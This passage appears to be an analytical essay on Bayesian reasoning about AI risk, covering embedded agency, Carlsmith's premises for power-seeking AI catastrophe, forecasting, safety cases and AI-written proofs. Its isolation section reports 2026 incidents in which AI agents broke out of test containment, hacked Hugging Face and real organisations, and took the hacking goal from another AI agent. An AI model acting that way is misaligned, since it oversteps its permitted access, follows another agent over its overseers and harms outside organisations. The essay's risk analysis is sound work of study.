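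The spelling checker is good evidence that the theory can help people find mistakes. Yet Bayes' theorem requires a common power of 1, and the best value was different, so the final program still departed from the ideal, much like the deliberately slow learning that Grünwald and van Ommen recommend. The comparison with Carnot is also limited, because the predictions of Solomonoff induction can't be computed, so nobody can measure how far a reasoner falls short of them. By contrast, an engineer who measures 35% efficiency in an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin knows that the maximum is 50%. Ngo's objection therefore succeeds against using the ideal as a description of advanced AI, but not against using parts of the theory to check a particular calculation.

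### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant raise a related difficulty by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. Such a model would also have to contain a full description of Emmy and of the model itself.

So Emmy's hypotheses do not include the true world. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "realizability" for the assumption that an agent's hypotheses do include it. Without realizability, the bound on prediction loss still holds, but credences may oscillate forever, as they did for the person with two equally wrong hypotheses about a coin. Probabilities may also be miscalibrated, and estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. The existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume realizability.

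Being part of the world also creates problems for how an agent chooses. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10. It first searches for proofs about what it would get from each option. If it finds a proof that the $5 option pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

1. If S is provable, a long enough search will find the proof, and the program will take the $5.
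2. S is then true. The program does get $5, and the second half of S holds because an "if … then" with a false first part counts as true.
3. The program's logic can therefore prove that S is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, any sentence with this property is provable.

So the program finds a proof of S and takes the $5. More computing power makes this worse, because the program makes the mistake only if it searches long enough. Someone who conditionalizes has a similar problem. If they are certain that they will not take the $10, the expected value of taking it is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing 0 by 0.

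Some of the difficulties have partial solutions. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a framework whose possible environments include other universal agents, and *From AGI to ASI* credits it with addressing both this problem and AIXI's inability to consider itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that people have usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct way of embedding AIXI fails. It reports both positive and negative results.

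An older approach, reflective oracles, lets agents reason about one another by randomising where they would otherwise contradict themselves. It still requires unlimited processing power, so its agents know all the consequences of their beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory can be useful even if no computer can run it, but they argue that an embedded agent has to solve problems that AIXI doesn't have. This is convincing because a larger computer makes an agent more powerful without making it larger than the world that contains it.

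### Multiplying the premises of an argument

People who estimate the risk from advanced AI have to choose which possibilities to list. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He gives a credence to each of six premises about what will happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true.

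| Premise | Credence | True so far | Fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
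| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises it to 12%. Carlsmith called the numbers unstable, and his low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

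Carlsmith lists several ways this method can mislead. When people judge the later premises, they may fail to imagine that the earlier ones are true, and so give the later ones too little credence. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that adding premises lowers the answer. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% will get at most 53% with six premises and 28% with twelve. Carlsmith reformulated the argument with three premises and got about 5% again. But he had deliberately made the two versions consistent, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

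The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, someone might build such systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. The full probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI is therefore

0.051 + 0.949 × (probability of catastrophe if some premise is false).

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, which makes the probability in brackets about 1–2%. If that probability were 10%, the total would be nearly 15%. The last column of the table shows where to look for missing routes. The third premise fails in 31% of cases, so the total depends a good deal on whether people might still deploy dangerous systems when safe ones are not much harder to build.

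In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk is at least 5% but thought the figure much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, which requires six conditions to hold together, with Soares's, which lists conditions any one of which could lead to catastrophe. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly argues that we should ask how likely humanity is to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected that 5% implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

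An open-ended list of routes has the opposite bias. If ten independent routes each have a probability of 5%, the probability that at least one occurs is 40%. With twenty routes it is 64%, so an author who keeps thinking of routes can reach almost any figure. The experiments on unpacking suggest that vivid descriptions will often make each route seem more probable. Routes also share conditions, and if all ten depend on one event with a probability of 10%, their combined probability cannot exceed 10%. Carlsmith notes that using few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things must go wrong together.

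The safest remedy for both biases is a tree whose branches cover every case, as in the last column of the table, with a probability of catastrophe for each branch. The tree shows which branch people disagree about, but it will not make them agree. Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that his numbers for the six premises, chosen before he saw Carlsmith's, gave 3%.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

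Evidence about the pace of AI progress bears mainly on Carlsmith's first premise. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

One reason may be that the trend has accelerated. The length of a software task can be measured by how long it takes a skilled human. Levine reports that the length AI systems complete about half the time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. Over two years, this length grows 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four. A forecaster who extended the older trend would have predicted far too little progress.

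This record of missed forecasts is a reason to raise forecasts of benchmark scores, but it is weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. If twenty benchmarks all improved because of the same advances, the misses are closer to one large error than to twenty separate ones. The record also supports only a limited change in the estimate of catastrophe. If Carlsmith treated his first premise as certain and left the rest unchanged, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. To go much higher, he would also have to change his mind about incentives, safety or how people respond.

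### When a safety argument assumes isolation

Developers give AI systems practice targets to test whether the systems can attack computers. These tests could cause harm if the test network's isolation fails. People who argue that the tests are harmless because the network is isolated are treating isolation as certain and leaving out this scenario.

Containment of AI systems failed more than once in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Levine adds that the agents got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not a human. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during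 cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

The omitted scenario warranted a probability of perhaps 1% or more, even before these incidents. People had to configure the tests, and the record of hospital dosing errors suggests that even careful people make mistakes at about that rate. The AI systems were also looking for weaknesses to exploit. A clean record would have been weak evidence of safety, because a leak can go unnoticed. If the initial probability of a leak is 2% and only half of all leaks are detected within a month, a month without a detected leak lowers that probability only to about 1%.

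The incidents make a very small probability much harder to defend. Suppose, for illustration, that developers had run 300 such tests and isolation had failed in two. If failures are independent and isolation fails once in a million tests on average, the probability of at least two failures is about 1 in 22 million. If it fails once in a hundred, the probability is about 80%. Even with 30,000 tests, the probability of at least two failures at the lower rate would be only about 1 in 2,300.

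The stakes also affect whether to include the scenario. At a probability of 1%, a leak that would cost $5 million has an expected cost of $50,000, so a second barrier that costs $20,000 and stops most leaks is worth buying. Running the test many times, or with many agents, raises the risk, but the runs are not independent because every agent on a shared network can use the same hole.

### Safety cases and guarantees

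A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, group such arguments by their main claim. A developer might argue that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. They also consider relying on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

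In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose checking an AI system against a specification of which effects on its surroundings are acceptable. A world model describes these effects mathematically, and a verifier has to show that the system meets the specification in that model. The result may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

Even if the verifier proves that harm is impossible in the model, the model may be wrong, as with the safety arguments for colliders. If there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong in some relevant way, and a 10% chance of harm if it is, the risk is 1 in 500, and no improvement to the proof can lower it. Embedded agency suggests that the chance of a wrong model will never be zero, because the model has to leave out most of the world.

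The guarantee has the advantage of placing the doubt in the model and the specification, which other people can inspect. In a safety case, an assumption such as "the network is isolated" can go unexamined among dozens of others. But a safety case can combine separate arguments, so that it doesn't depend on any single one, and can use evidence that nobody knows how to express in a mathematical model. Neither approach would have prevented the incidents of 2026 if the people applying it had simply assumed the network was isolated. A developer who uses either needs to monitor the main assumptions while the system runs and decide in advance what to do if one fails.

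### How far to trust a proof written by AI

Mathematics seems to offer a guarantee that needs no world model. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

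A reader who has not checked a proof is uncertain about a matter of logic and has to judge the proof partly by its author's record. If an informal proof has 300 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole proof has a 74% chance of being sound. A reader who would give the theorem a credence of 0.5 if the proof were unsound should therefore have an overall credence of 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.87. When an AI system wrote the proof, having the same system check it may help little, because whatever caused a mistake could also cause the system to overlook it.

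Formal checking removes nearly all doubt about the steps of a proof. It leaves open whether the checking software works, whether the proof relies on extra assumptions, and whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. Levine describes a hypothetical AI tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. For instance, if a definition accidentally covers only finite sets, a proof that passes the check establishes nothing about infinite sets.

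If the chance of any such problem is 2%, the reader's credence should be 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. That is higher than most people's credence in a long proof they have checked themselves, but lower than the certainty that the probability axioms require for a theorem. A careful reader who wants to rely on the result should spend their time checking the definitions and the statement of the theorem, since the software has already checked the rest.
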